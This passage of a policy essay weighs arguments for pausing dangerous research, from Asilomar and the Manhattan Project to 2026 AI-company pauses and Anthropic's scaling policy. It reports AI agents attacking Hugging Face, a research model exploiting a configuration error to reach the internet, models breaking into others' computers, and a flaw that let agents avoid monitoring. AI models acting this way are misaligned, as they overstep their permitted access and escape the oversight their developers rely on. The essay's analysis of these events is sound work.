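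Outsiders proved more capable of judging research than many scientists had feared. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the riskier recombinant DNA experiments at Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It appointed a review board of residents, none of them a molecular biologist, who heard both sides for months and then let the work go ahead with a few extra safeguards.

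Watson came to regard the episode as a mistake because the feared harms never appeared. But the biologists of 1974 did not know this would happen, and people knew it by 1980 partly because the NIH and others had paid for tests. Deferring some experiments for a few months and slowing others for a few years was a modest sacrifice for finding out. Still, the absence of harm does not prove that the precautions were needed.

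In February 2025 about 300 people gathered at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary of the 1975 conference on recombinant DNA. The organisers invited ethicists, social scientists and officials as well as biologists, and put biological weapons and AI on the agenda. Groups of participants wrote separate appeals, called entreaties, including one against creating mirror life, but the meeting did not agree on a single set of rules. The organisers had answered the complaint that the 1975 agenda was too narrow, but the new meeting covered so many subjects that there was no one experiment to stop and no funder who could enforce a common decision.

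### Principles and a letter

In January 2017, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks, brought AI researchers together at the same conference centre. They adopted 23 principles, keeping only those that at least 90 percent of the participants supported. They agreed that builders share responsibility for the moral implications of advanced AI, that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and that self-improving systems need strict controls. Researchers from OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed. Unlike Berg's group, they did not name any research to postpone, so it was hard to tell whether a signatory had broken the agreement.

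The same institute sought an actual halt in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. In an open letter, it called on all laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, publicly and verifiably, and on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than 30,000 people eventually signed, including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and Elon Musk, but the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic did not sign. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, though he added that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. No leading company announced a pause. Musk launched an AI company, xAI, that July, and it released its first model in November.

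In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) says a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models of the time were too weak to teach anyone much about controlling dangerous ones. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a reasonable objection to pausing for alignment research. But *Pause Giant AI Experiments* called on laboratories to use the six months to agree on safety protocols that outside experts would audit, which did not require stronger models. Amodei himself now wants common standards and outside evaluators.

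### "Pacing the Frontier"

The next appeal came from the companies' own employees, who published an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", on 28 July 2026. *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (SiliconANGLE, 2026) reports 1,134 signatories that day. Amodei was one of them. The signatories asked the American government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*, 2026). *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) describes the tools as being for use if a slowdown ever became necessary.

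So the signatories did not ask anyone, including themselves, to stop. thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, defends this kind of preparation, arguing that companies and governments will be unable to coordinate in an emergency unless someone has laid the groundwork. That is right but incomplete. Berg's committee could ask colleagues to stop because its members were stopping too, and Berg had put off his own experiment three years earlier. According to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026), Altman said that OpenAI had helped word the signatories' request.

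Amodei went further in September. He wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable version of the agents that had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July might do catastrophic damage. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives outside evaluators continuing access like that of an employee, so that they can check whether it follows its own safety rules.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law stands in the way.
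3. Democratic governments seek an agreement with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify it.

Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone, and Altman said OpenAI would match it. Musk posted that "Dario is right", but Outlook India's *Why AI's Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither Musk nor Altman endorsed the full plan. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* recounts that Washington and Beijing both rejected the call, so the third step soon looked remote.

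Amodei specified that pacing does not mean halting training. He also wrote that building AI too fast "is reckless". By the definition of recklessness used for other builders, a company that knows it is going too fast has to slow down, even if it has no plan to get others to do the same.

### How the company pauses ended

OpenAI paused twice in 2026, each time after its own systems had misbehaved. After the attack on Hugging Face, it stopped running its frontier models in research clusters for certain tasks, including those that could execute code. OpenAI wrote that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays". The training pause was partial, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). On 18 August, smaller training runs and evaluations were continuing, but the largest planned runs of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns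 by trial and reward, were still on hold. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* that the largest of these restarted on 28 August.

The second pause followed an incident on 20 September, when a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped training its most capable models, cut off their internet access and set teams of AI agents to try to break out of their restricted environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, which the company says it fixed. It resumed training on 1 October but announced this only on 23 October, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI safety, published weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems in a pilot review earlier in the year. One weakness could have let agents avoid monitoring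 for hundreds of their actions. OpenAI said it had patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not verified the fixes. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol on 17 November, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026).

Anthropic delayed its next model for a different reason. It wanted better alignment and better protection for the model's weights before it began pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of data. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had put off pretraining by at least six weeks, from November to January, and said no incident had prompted this. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, with more than 100 other employees to follow, and that Amodei said the delay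 would last longer if he was not satisfied by January. Smaller-scale research continued, and he acknowledged that it would make up some of the lost time.

This pause was still in effect in early December, but Anthropic gave up less in November than the word "pause" suggests, because sales continued. Anthropic's *Announcements* lists the release of Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November and the start of the company's share-sale roadshow the next day. Selling a finished model is consistent with delaying the next one, and the delay may prove expensive later.

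Anthropic also adopted a 14-day wait before it uses a new frontier model to help build later ones. The wait could lengthen over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026). Amodei suggested that legislation could require a wait of 60 to 90 days, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). The gap between the two figures roughly indicates how much caution he thinks a company can exercise when its rivals are not bound.

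These companies did pause, but none did so by agreement, and each decided for itself when it was safe to start again.

### The conditions of 1974 and those of 2026

AI comes closest to meeting the condition that few laboratories do the work. Alberto thinks two American companies dominate the frontier, and the largest training runs need data centres that are hard to hide. Recombinant DNA techniques, by contrast, soon spread to any competent laboratory. But a pact between two companies would not hold for long. In the ten days of November when Anthropic and OpenAI released their new models, Google released three and the Chinese company Alibaba released one.

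No common funder can discipline AI companies as the NIH could discipline biologists. The companies get their money from customers and investors, who mostly want them to go faster. UA.News reports that Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed on the Nasdaq on 19 November. A government could instead discipline the companies by passing a law, and could also settle whether competition law allows rivals to agree on a slower pace.

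It is harder to say what an AI company should stop doing than it was for biologists in 1974, who knew whether they were putting a tumour virus into bacteria. "More powerful than GPT-4" was an attempt at a similarly clear limit, but nobody can be sure how powerful a model will be before training it. In its essay of 30 November, OpenAI proposed thresholds based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and promised to publish its progress on that measure. Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4* (2026) says OpenAI wants the first threshold to depend on whether people can still monitor the models. With a threshold of this kind, outsiders would at least know when a company had crossed it.

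AI also lacks a technical fix like Brenner's. Blocking internet access is a worthwhile form of physical containment, but a model, unlike bacteria, can look for configuration errors. The equivalent of biological containment would be a model that could do no harm even if it got out, and nobody knows how to build one that is also as capable as customers want. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, Amodei hopes to use the time for alignment, testing and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Nobody knows when this research will be finished, so a pause that waited for it could be long.

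In one respect AI builders have a better case for stopping than Berg did, because they have watched their own systems break into other people's computers, while nobody had seen the harm Berg acted to prevent.

### Stopping only if others stop

Many builders now say they would slow down if their rivals did. Signatories of "Pacing the Frontier" cited "intense competitive pressure", and Axios calls the situation a prisoner's dilemma. In that game, each player does better by racing, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if both held back. Only an outside penalty or reward can make holding back the better choice for each player.

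But people who believe that a race could kill everyone should prefer a joint pause to racing alone. Suppose two companies each value a joint pause at 3, racing while the other pauses at 2, a race between them at 1, and pausing alone at 0. If *p* is the chance that the rival will pause, then pausing is worth 3*p* and racing is worth 2*p* + (1 − *p*), or *p* + 1. Pausing is better whenever *p* is more than one half. Game theorists call this an assurance game, and the obstacle to a joint pause is distrust. If the 3 and the 2 are swapped, so that racing alone is the best outcome, the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, in which racing is better at every value of *p*. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate the two positions a company might be in. A chief executive who says he would gladly stop if others did is claiming to be in the first game, where evidence about his rivals should change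 his conduct, though his shareholders may prefer to race alone.

A conditional promise is reasonable for danger that rivals would create anyway, but it doesn't excuse the danger a company creates by itself. If a company's agents can escape from a test and attack a hospital, stopping the test removes that danger whatever anyone else does. Berg did not need other laboratories to agree before he deferred his experiment, and OpenAI did not wait for Anthropic in July or September. How far the race argument can justify the remaining danger is a separate question.

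Even when it is reasonable for a builder to pause only if others do, stating that condition does not fulfil the builder's duty. In Hindriks's example, parents on a beach each have a duty to get the others to help launch a boat, and a parent who only waited for volunteers would fail in that duty. A builder who is waiting for others to pause therefore has a duty to try to get them to do so.

An offer to pause research by agreement should first specify which training would stop, for how long, who would have to join, and what evidence of their compliance would be enough. Otherwise rivals cannot accept it and the public cannot tell whether it was sincere. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might get ahead. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi asks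 whether Amodei would still oppose a pause that bound every relevant party. If he would, competition is not what prevents him from pausing. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe safe AI was impossible, but he does not say what would convince him, and in February the company had dropped an earlier pledge to pause.

The builder should also make its own conduct easy to check before asking others to do the same. OpenAI complained in its November essay that it often makes safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Outside evaluators could supply some of that knowledge, so admitting them is the most useful thing a company can do alone. According to thezvi, companies have so far given less access than they promised because they have trade secrets to protect. Those secrets are real, but banks let government supervisors see information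 that competitors would pay for.

A company that says only binding rules can solve the problem has to support such rules when legislators propose them, including ones that would cost it more than its rivals. Amodei has published five principles for legislation and opposes weakening companies' liability for harm, which counts in his favour. Until such rules exist, a company should take the precautions it can manage alone, and tell the public promptly when it pauses research and when it resumes.

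An engineer can do less, though still much more than sign a letter. She can ask her managers what agreement the company would accept, and press them to publish the answer. She can also work on methods for verifying what is running in a data centre. Without these methods, no government will trust another's promise to slow down.

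## Testing the argument that someone else would build it

People who work on a dangerous project despite their doubts often say that refusing would change nothing, because somebody else would do the work. This is the replaceability argument. An engineer can make it about her own job. A company or a government can make it about a whole technology, usually adding that whoever built it instead would be less careful. This version is the race argument. Philosophers have examined the engineer's version since the 1970s, mostly with invented cases. The race argument has a real history, because the American atomic bomb project began with one.

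### George and the keener candidate

*Against Utilitarianism*, an online abridgement of the philosopher Bernard Williams's 1973 critique of utilitarianism, describes an imaginary chemist called George who has just finished his doctorate and can't find work. George's health is poor, his wife has had to take a job, and the strain is harming their small children. An older chemist offers him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical warfare, which George opposes. The older chemist replies that the laboratory will carry on without George, and that the next candidate has no scruples and would probably push the research harder.

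A utilitarian judges an act by its effect on everyone's well-being, and so seems bound to say that George should obviously take the job, because his family would gain and the weapons would advance more slowly than if the keener man took it. Williams objected that this leaves out the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. *Utilitarianism and Integrity* (Pomona College, 2021) explains that he thought the utilitarian doctrine of "negative responsibility" makes people answer for too much, including what others do. He also thought that nobody can reason this way and keep his integrity, since George would have to treat his deepest convictions as one more consideration that others can outweigh.

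Jonathan Glover defended the opposite view in his 1975 paper *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It*. Glover was a consequentialist, so he judged acts by their results. He noticed that a hired killer could use the scientist's excuse just as well, since someone else will always take that job too. Most people don't take the excuse seriously, but he found it very hard to refute.

The usual retort, "What if everyone did that?", doesn't refute the argument that someone else would build the technology. Glover cites the philosopher David Lyons, who pointed out that the question has to describe the act fully. If everyone took a weapons post only when an equally able person would otherwise take it, things would be much as they are.

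Glover placed more hope in side effects. If George refuses, he can look for more useful research, his refusal may slightly lower the standing of weapons work among his colleagues, and he can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. If he takes the job and secretly works slowly, he has to deceive people every day, and the habit may spread to the rest of his life. Williams had already answered some of this by arguing that George was too obscure to set an example, and that a utilitarian who believes the job is right should dismiss any guilt about it as irrational. Glover conceded that side effects won't always settle the matter, for instance when a scientist has little influence and a large family to feed.

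Glover and Williams disagreed most about integrity. Glover compared Williams's view to a line of Solzhenitsyn's, that the lie may come into the world but not through me. He worried that other people usually suffer when someone keeps his own hands clean in this way. In another of Williams's examples, soldiers will shoot twenty captives unless a visitor called Jim shoots one of them. If Jim refuses in order to protect his integrity, nineteen people die whom he could have saved. Glover thought we could admire a man who couldn't pull the trigger and still think he had chosen wrongly.

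Glover is right that avoiding personal wrongdoing can't matter more than preventing a catastrophe. If George knew that his refusal would put a deadlier weapon in the world, he would need a better reason to refuse than protecting his own character. But in the story George knows that the laboratory will fill the post, who will take it, and how hard that man will work. Real people seldom know these things, and George heard them all from someone who wants him to accept. Without that knowledge, he couldn't be sure that refusing would harm anyone, and his objection to making weapons would be reason enough to refuse.

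### Small contributions and surplus ones

Engineers on large projects can also say that their own part is too small to matter. Glover answered with a story about a hundred armed bandits who descend on a village where a hundred people are eating lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's food. A week later the bandits have moral doubts, so each takes a single bean from every bowl instead. Nobody could notice the loss of one bean, and each bandit goes home satisfied that he has harmed no one, but the villagers again have no lunch. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the harm. Pomona College's *Making No Difference* (2021) calculates that fraction as a hundred beans, or one lunch.

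He didn't apply this to all-or-nothing outcomes such as elections, where a surplus vote changes nothing. Extinction is also all or nothing, but its probability comes in degrees, and a small contribution to a dangerous technology can slightly increase the chance of disaster.

Derek Parfit took the argument further in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Suppose two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment, and either bullet alone would have killed him. Neither gunman made a difference, given what the other did, but it would be absurd to say that neither did wrong. Parfit held that an act can be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people, even if it harms nobody by itself. He also warned against ignoring tiny chances. If a reactor has many components, each with a one in a million chance of failing disastrously on any day, and an engineer ignores each of those chances, there will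 fairly soon be a catastrophe.

Parfit's case differs from George's in that both gunmen fire, whereas the keener chemist has done nothing yet and never will if George takes the job. Parfit's example therefore applies best to colleagues on a project with more staff than it needs, none of whom can excuse her part by saying that the others would have managed without her. It also shows that someone can act wrongly without making a difference, but not that George's refusal would make anybody safer.

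### Counting what a substitute would have done

Whether refusing helps depends partly on how much of the work a substitute would do. Suppose a person's work raises the chance of catastrophe by *d*, and a substitute would have produced a share *r* of that effect. The difference the person makes is

(1 − *r*) × *d*

If *d* is 0.00001, or one in 100,000, and *r* is 0.9, then with 8 billion people alive, the person's choice to do the work causes 0.1 × 0.00001 × 8 billion, or 8,000, expected deaths. With no substitute available, it would cause 80,000. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody can measure *d* or *r* for a real engineer. But if *d* is anywhere near this size, being 90 percent replaceable is a poor excuse. The substitute would have to supply more than 99.998 percent of the effect to bring the expected deaths below one.

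A syndicated commentary on NDTV predicts that AI company staff who quit over safety "will simply be replaced". That is probably close to the truth for junior posts with hundreds of applicants. But a company usually offers a job first to the person it thinks best, so the next candidate will tend to be a little worse or start a little later. He also has to leave his previous work. If he comes from a rival AI company, his move slows that company down, but if he comes from safety research, his work there is lost. *r* also falls when many people refuse together, because a company can replace one specialist in large training runs much more easily than fifty. Glover used the word "spiral" for the process by which some people's choices encourage others to do the same, and he thought people often underrated it.

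In George's case *r* is greater than 1 because the keener man would do more harm than George, so George lowers the danger by accepting the job. Builders who expect a worse replacement are in the same position if they are right. But this belief flatters them and helps them justify well-paid work, so they should want evidence for it.

The formula covers only the work itself. An engineer's results can also speed up rivals by showing them what is possible, and a famous researcher who joins a company helps it raise money and attract other talented people. A less famous substitute might do the same technical work without those effects.

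For work that makes a technology safer, *d* is negative and the sign of the result reverses. A safety researcher who lowers the chance of catastrophe by 0.00001 and is 90 percent replaceable saves 8,000 expected lives. She can't discount the harm she does because she is replaceable and still claim credit for saving the full 80,000. Her work may also increase the risk by making the product easier to sell. If this raises the chance of catastrophe by 0.000002, and no substitute's work would have done the same, it causes 16,000 expected deaths, twice as many as her work prevents.

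### The German bomb

The physicists who pressed for an atomic bomb in 1939 had good reason to fear that Germany would build one first. German chemists had discovered fission, and several of the best nuclear physicists were still in Germany. In a letter drafted by Szilárd, Einstein pointed out that Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had seized. In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that a few kilograms of nearly pure uranium-235 would be enough for a bomb that an aircraft could carry. They thought the only effective defence was the threat to retaliate with a similar weapon, so they urged Britain to start work even if it never meant to attack with one. Nagamiya notes that many of the scientists at Los Alamos were Jewish refugees, who feared a Nazi bomb for personal as well as strategic reasons.

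They were mistaken about how close Germany was to a bomb, but not unreasonable. By 1942 German officials had concluded that a bomb was unlikely to be ready in time for the war, and they kept the research small, but the Allies didn't know this. In late 1943 the United States sent an intelligence mission, code-named Alsos, to follow the armies through Europe and find out how far the Germans had got. In November 1944, after the capture of Strasbourg, the mission's scientific head, the physicist Samuel Goudsmit, read the papers that the physicist Carl Friedrich von Weizsäcker had left there. He concluded that Germany had no bomb and would not have one soon. Some officials suspected that the Germans had planted the papers. The mission removed most of that doubt in April 1945, when it found, in a cave at Haigerloch, a small experimental reactor that had never sustained a chain reaction.

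Goudsmit later wrote that he told an American officer it was wonderful that they wouldn't have to use their own bomb. The officer replied that if the United States had such a weapon, it was going to use it. Roosevelt and Churchill had agreed in September 1944, two months before Strasbourg, that they might use the bomb against Japan. Few scientists at Los Alamos heard of Goudsmit's finding at the time, and Joseph Rotblat, who had learned that the Germans had given up their bomb project, was almost the only one who left because of it. But everyone knew in May 1945 that Germany had surrendered, and the work went on at full speed until the Trinity test in July.

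There were other arguments for continuing, above all the hope of ending the war with Japan without an invasion. That may have been a good reason, but it was a new one, and most of the people who had joined to deter Hitler never considered whether they accepted it, as they needed to. Whatever the reason for building it, the bomb would outlast the emergency. Philosophy Now's *No Consolation For Kalashnikov* uses Szilárd to illustrate this problem. The project also started another race, this time with the Soviet Union, which had spies inside the project and built its own bomb by 1949.

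### Each company's careless rival

Frontier AI companies have used the race argument almost from the start. OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 partly because they didn't trust Google with the technology. In 2021, a group that had left OpenAI, partly over safety, founded Anthropic. Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, launched xAI in 2023 as an alternative to OpenAI. Each time, people who wanted a more trustworthy developer in the lead added another company to the race.

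If every company believes it is the most careful, at most one is right. Two careful companies could still both be right to fear a less careful third. But Sharma and Monalisa observe in The Indian Express that each company can think itself responsible while the race as a whole is irresponsible.

Jacob Coxon made a similar charge when he left Anthropic in September 2026. He wrote that his former colleagues are racing because "they believe no one else will act responsibly" (quoted in Financial Express, 2026). He thought trying to solve alignment this fast "should require extraordinary confidence that there are no better trajectories available". His point is that the belief helps make itself true. A company that speeds up for fear of a careless rival gives that rival a reason to speed up too, and each can then cite the other's pace as proof that it was right.

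Amodei answers that the size of the danger depends heavily on how developers train, test and restrain their systems. On this view, a careful company at the frontier reduces the danger directly and also sets an example. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. thezvi, who quotes this, accepts that it works but replies that Anthropic is encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices. He adds that a company can set an example from second place, as Amodei admits.

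Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 percent if a careful company leads and 15 percent if a careless one does. If the careful company competes and has an even chance of leading, the risk falls from 15 to 12.5 percent. But if its competing also leaves everyone less time for safety work, and this adds more than 2.5 percentage points to the risk, the world would be safer if it stayed out. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows the real ones. To defend competing, Amodei has to believe that a more careful leader would reduce the risk by more than the haste increases it, while Coxon has to believe the opposite.

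The premise that someone else would build it is even weaker between countries. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence, and that an American rush to build it could provoke the race it was meant to win. They see three dangers in such a race: the other side wins, fear of a sudden shift in power starts a war, or humans lose control of the AI. The third danger separates AI from the atomic bomb, because the country that built the first bomb controlled it. The first country to build superintelligence might not control it, in which case being first would hardly matter.

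### Anthropic's scaling policy of February 2026

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out how it manages catastrophic risks, with a version that includes the race argument. The new version dropped a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable, which had implied that the company would pause if it couldn't meet that standard. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) explains that if one developer paused while others went ahead, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and responsible ones would lose their ability to do safety research. The company admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

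An appendix describes two situations in which Anthropic still commits to delay as needed. Both involve "highly capable" models, roughly those that could automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams.

- Anthropic is ahead, with clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It will then delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead.
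- Anthropic has strong evidence that all the competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make a strong safety argument of that kind. It will then delay until its own protections are at least as good as theirs.

The company doesn't promise to delay if it is in a close race with a careless rival, which is the situation it fears, or if it can't tell which situation it is in. It needs clear or strong evidence before either of its commitments to delay applies, but it needs no evidence to continue. The burden of proof therefore falls on those who favor delay, much as it did in 1944, when officials went on building while they waited for more proof that there was no German bomb.

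The change was smaller than it looked, because earlier versions of the policy already had an escape clause, as Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI. The first version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency. The second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The old policy started from strong future safeguards that Anthropic could lower if rivals didn't match them. The new one starts from weaker safeguards and adds stronger ones if rivals adopt them, or if Anthropic has a clear lead.

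Williams and Freund on balance prefer the new policy, because they think honesty is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. The old rules also gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would have triggered expensive measures or a pause. But they warn that other companies may use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments, and that a real pause could have shown governments how serious the danger was. They add that if competition is the obstacle, Anthropic should by its own logic push harder for regulation.

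In April, Anthropic clarified that it remains free to pause even when its policy doesn't require it (Anthropic, 2026, list of changes). It used that freedom in November by slowing the development of its new models, according to Tahiti Infos' *Anthropic a ralenti le rythme de développement de ses nouveaux modèles d’IA*. If it remains at the frontier after this delay, the claim that a careful company can't stop alone without falling behind will look weaker.

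### When the race argument would justify building

A builder could reasonably rely on the race argument if four conditions held together:

1. A less careful rival really would build the technology, and about as soon.
2. The builder is more careful by a margin large enough to outweigh the danger that its own racing adds.
3. No workable agreement to hold back is available, and the builder has tried to get one.
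4. The builder will stop if any of the first three turns out to be false.

In 1942 the Manhattan Project met the first three conditions, as far as anyone could tell. Nobody could have trusted an agreement with Hitler, and few people would have been indifferent between a Nazi bomb and an American one. The project failed the fourth condition because nobody had decided beforehand what the government would do if the German threat disappeared, and the people who learned that it had disappeared were not the ones who had joined because of it.

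AI companies have real rivals, so the first condition partly holds, although each company's haste helps create the rivals it fears. The second is in serious doubt after a year in which models from both Anthropic and OpenAI broke into other organisations' computers. A company that claims to be much safer than its competitors should let outsiders check, because its own opinion is weak evidence. The companies have only begun to seek an agreement, so they can't yet say that none is possible.

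To meet the fourth condition, a company should publish in advance what evidence would end its case for racing, and give the decision to someone who doesn't profit from continuing. Anthropic's policy partly does this by naming circumstances in which it would delay, but the company itself judges whether they apply. Until outsiders can judge that too, the race argument gives AI companies some reason to stay in the field, but much less reason to lead it or move at full speed.

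An engineer who stays because "a careful company has to win" is relying on her employer's argument, so it justifies her work only under the conditions that would justify the company's. She can ask her managers what would make them stop. If they have no answer, she can only argue that someone else would do her job, which excuses her only to the extent that it is true.

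## Objecting from inside the project

An engineer who doubts a project can ask her managers what would make them stop, advise against a decision, organise a petition, refuse a particular task, or report a danger to an outside authority. The best-documented objections came from scientists at the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, who tried in the summer of 1945 to influence how the United States would use the atomic bomb.

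### The Franck Report

The Interim Committee, a small group advising President Harry Truman on atomic policy, met on 31 May and 1 June 1945 and supported using the bomb on Japan without warning. Compton briefed his Chicago staff on 2 June, which set off a flurry of activity, according to *The Manhattan Project*, an online history. On 11 June seven of them, led by the physicist James Franck and including Szilárd, finished a reply.

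In *The Franck Report* (1945), Franck, Hughes and colleagues felt obliged to speak on national policy because they knew of a grave danger "of which the rest of mankind is unaware", though they did not "presume to speak authoritatively". This was a strong reason, because secrecy meant that nobody outside the project could raise the alarm.

Franck's committee expected an arms race. British, French and Russian physicists already knew the basic science, and the committee thought rivals might overcome the American head start in three or four years. (The Soviet Union tested its first bomb four years later.) Having more bombs than anyone else wouldn't make Americans safe, because an enemy that feared being outgunned might strike first, and a few large cities held much of the country's industry. Only an international agreement could prevent the race, and agreement required trust. A country that had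 secretly built such a weapon and suddenly used it would struggle to convince anyone that it wanted the weapon abolished.

The committee therefore proposed showing the bomb to representatives of the United Nations in a desert or on a barren island. The United States could still use it against Japan afterwards, if the United Nations and the American public approved, perhaps after an ultimatum. To readers who thought international control was hopeless, the committee argued instead that if a race was coming anyway, America should start it as late as possible, and so shouldn't reveal the bomb yet. But a demonstration would reveal the bomb just as an attack would, so this argument also counted against the committee's own proposal. In both cases, the committee was asking readers to weigh American lives in 1945 against a danger that was still years away.

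Franck went to Washington on 12 June to give the report to Henry Stimson, the secretary of war. An aide told him that Stimson was out of town, which the Nuclear Museum in Albuquerque says was untrue. The report was left with a covering note from Compton, who objected that it ignored the lives a quick end to the war might save. By later accounts, Franck had joined the project on condition that he could present his views on the bomb's use to someone at the highest level.

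### The Scientific Panel's answer

The Interim Committee's own scientific advisers were Compton, Oppenheimer, Fermi and Ernest Lawrence, a physicist from Berkeley. On 16 June, in *Recommendations on the Immediate Use of Nuclear Weapons*, Compton, Lawrence and colleagues (1945) reported disagreement among scientists and sided with those who wanted to use the bomb. They could "propose no technical demonstration likely to bring an end to the war" and saw no acceptable alternative to military use.

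There were practical reasons to doubt that a demonstration would work. The bomb might fail in front of its audience, few bombs would be ready, and an explosion in a desert might not impress Japan's military leaders. Japan did not surrender in the three days between Hiroshima and Nagasaki, which supports these doubts but is less informative about whether clearer surrender terms would have helped.

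The four advisers added that, as scientists, they had "no claim to special competence" in the political, social and military problems that atomic power raised. That was true, but they had just answered a political question, since nobody can use physics to predict what will make a government surrender. Franck's committee had made a similar disclaimer and concluded that the country's political leaders needed to study the matter. It was easy for the panel to be modest, because it had just endorsed what the Interim Committee already favoured.

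On 21 June the Interim Committee agreed with the panel. According to OSTI, the US energy department's office for scientific information, it decided that the bomb should be used as soon as possible, without warning, against a war plant surrounded by other buildings. The panel had also advised telling Russia, France and China about the weapon beforehand and asking for suggestions on cooperation. The committee instead chose only to have Truman mention a new kind of weapon to the Soviet Union at the coming Potsdam conference. Ralph Bard, the navy's under secretary and a member of the committee, then urged giving Japan a few days' warning, but he didn't change the decision.

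### A poll and a petition

Szilárd had already tried to bypass the project's leaders. In late May he visited James Byrnes, who sat on the Interim Committee and would soon be secretary of state, and found him unsympathetic. In July he wrote a petition asking Truman not to use atomic bombs unless the United States had published its surrender terms in detail and Japan had refused them. Even then, he wanted the president to weigh his moral responsibilities before deciding. Szilárd argued that America's lead in atomic weapons brought an "obligation of restraint".

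Seventy scientists in Chicago signed the final version of Szilárd's petition, or 69 by the Nuclear Museum's count, which also includes 67 signatures at Oak Ridge. Szilárd hoped that Teller would circulate the petition at Los Alamos, but Teller first consulted Oppenheimer, who had signed the panel's recommendation only weeks before. Oppenheimer told him that politicians in Washington were considering the question and that the laboratory's scientists should stay out of it. Nobody at Los Alamos signed.

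The Chicago scientists disagreed among themselves, so Compton asked for a poll. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) says he gave the questions to eight section chiefs, who showed them individually to some of their staff. Gizmodo reports that 150 of about 250 scientists answered.

| Preferred course | Share |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way would bring surrender soonest at least cost to American forces | 15% |
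| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender before full use | 26% |
| Give a public demonstration but make no military use of the bomb | 11% |
| Keep the bomb secret and don't use it in this war | 2% |

Altogether, 83 percent wanted some kind of demonstration first, but 87 percent would accept full military use, most of them only if Japan still refused to surrender. The most popular answer, a "military demonstration in Japan," was ambiguous. It might mean bombing an isolated base or, on a broad reading, a city. Compton told the army that this answer matched his own preference, though he had already advised direct military use. Both sides could cite the result in their favor, so it put little pressure on anyone.

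Szilárd sent the petition through official channels. Compton passed it to the army, and Groves held it until 1 August before forwarding it to Stimson's office, where it was filed. The order to use the bombs had gone out on 25 July. Truman had not seen the petition when the first bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August. Groves had been looking for evidence to prosecute Szilárd under the Espionage Act. Military censors later blacked out a sentence of the Franck Report and changed "million" to "thousand" where it described how many times more destructive the bomb was than a rocket.

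### Overruled in 1949

Four years later, Oppenheimer was himself overruled. In October 1949, soon after the first Soviet atomic test, the US Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, which he chaired, whether to make an all-out effort to build a hydrogen bomb. All eight members present advised against it. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wrote that such a weapon should never be produced, because its destructive power had no natural limit and it might become a means of genocide. The other two, Fermi and Rabi, called the weapon "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite other countries to renounce it too.

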